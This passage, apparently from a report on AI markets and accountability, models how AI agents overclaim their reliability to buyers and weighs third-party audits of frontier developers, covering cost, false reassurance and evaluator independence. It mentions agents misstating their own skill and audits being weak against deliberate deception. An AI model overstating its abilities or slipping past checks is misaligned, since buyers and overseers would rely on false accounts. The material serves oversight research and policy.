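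In the model, reliable and unreliable agents can advertise the same skill for free, so buyers learn nothing from the advertisements. This is again a pooling outcome. Reliability costs money and earns no extra trust, so no provider pays for it. The gain from overclaiming, *g*, is what an unreliable agent would earn if buyers believed it was reliable, minus what it would earn if they knew it was not.

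Mittal proposes three remedies. Agents would publish evidence of how often they succeed, buyers or independent testers would set them tasks with known answers, and a shared record would preserve their results. Together these impose a cost, *c*, on an unreliable agent that keeps up a false claim. It has to get through the tests, and it loses future work if buyers catch it. Reliable and unreliable agents separate when

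*c* > *g*,

provided that proving its skill costs a reliable agent less than *g*. The condition has the same form as the earlier one for a useful certificate.

In a small simulation that illustrates the threshold, reliable agents succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Without checks, the share of providers that invest in reliability falls from half to almost none, and buyers get 55% reliability. When *c* is one and a half times *g*, about 58% of providers invest, and buyers get close to 92%. The difference grows when agents pass work along a chain. Five agents in a row that each succeed 55% of the time produce a correct result only about 5% of the time. Mittal chose these numbers and no real agents took part, so the simulation shows how the model works but is weak evidence about actual markets.

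An agent in this setting may overclaim without lying, because language models assess their own ability poorly. It is like Corts's confident seller, who makes a claim without having tested it. Taking the majority answer from several agents may not help, since agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

The remedies suit claims about everyday skills better than claims about safety. They work only when someone can check the answers to a task and agents keep the same identity long enough to build up a record. A buyer can soon discover that an agent summarises contracts badly, but cannot test a claim about catastrophic risk by letting a catastrophe happen. Mittal also proposes that testers publish their results in enough detail for others to reproduce them, but developers often consider such detail too sensitive to release.

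Audits can still help meet the same condition for developers by making it more likely that someone exposes a false claim. In the earlier estimate, legal penalties of $1.1 billion would deter a lie worth $200 million only if the chance of getting caught was at least 18%. An audit with a 30% chance of exposing the lie would raise the expected penalty to $330 million. Audits at level 1 or 2 may not reach 30%, though, because they are weak against deliberate deception.

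### Do audits favour large firms?

An audit costs roughly the same whether a developer is large or small. A $600,000 audit takes 0.003% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion and 6% at one that brings in $10 million. Brundage and colleagues define frontier developers by what their models can do, so a small company with a highly capable model would need an audit too. Large companies can also spare more staff to answer auditors' questions and to lobby over standards.

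A small developer may gain more from a good audit than a large one, because customers already know the large companies, while a newcomer has no record to point to. Lower requirements for less advanced models would reduce the burden of audits on small developers. A fund that charged developers in proportion to revenue would reduce it further, and developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. To limit the industry's influence on standards, Brundage and colleagues want the oversight body's board to include many people from outside both AI and auditing.

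Small developers may be unable to get an auditor, because few people are qualified and those who are may prefer famous clients. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, although those systems need an audit most. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, and training for academic researchers who already have many of the technical skills.

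### Can an audit reassure people falsely?

Suppose half of all developers have a serious hidden problem, and a brief audit finds 30% of these problems and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the developer has no such problem rises from 50% to only 59%. An audit that finds 90% of the problems would raise it to 91%. The public may take either result to mean that the developer has no serious problem. People have long misunderstood financial audits in the same way, tending to think that an audit rules out fraud when the auditor has promised much less.

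The teams may be too small. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, but regards it as a pilot.

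Evaluators may also go easy on a developer without taking its money. METR runs on donations and gets free access to developers' models, but accepts no payment for this work. That removes the fee that corrupted auditors in Gujarat, but METR still cannot do its job if developers stop inviting it. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted their Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. A legal right of access would ease this pressure, because a developer could not respond to a harsh report by shutting the evaluators out.

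Defenders of audits reply that without them, people would have to rely on what developers publish about themselves, which may be more misleading. An audit is less likely to give false comfort if it clearly states what the auditors could not examine. Apollo Research's reports on OpenAI are supposed to do this. The experiment with good and bad AI systems suggests, however, that readers may not make good use of this information.

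An accurate audit also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. After a bad audit, an insurer could raise its premium or a government could refuse to buy the model. Either response could put pressure on AI developers, as the regulator's penalties did on polluters in Gujarat, especially if the insurer or government announces the rule before the audit begins.
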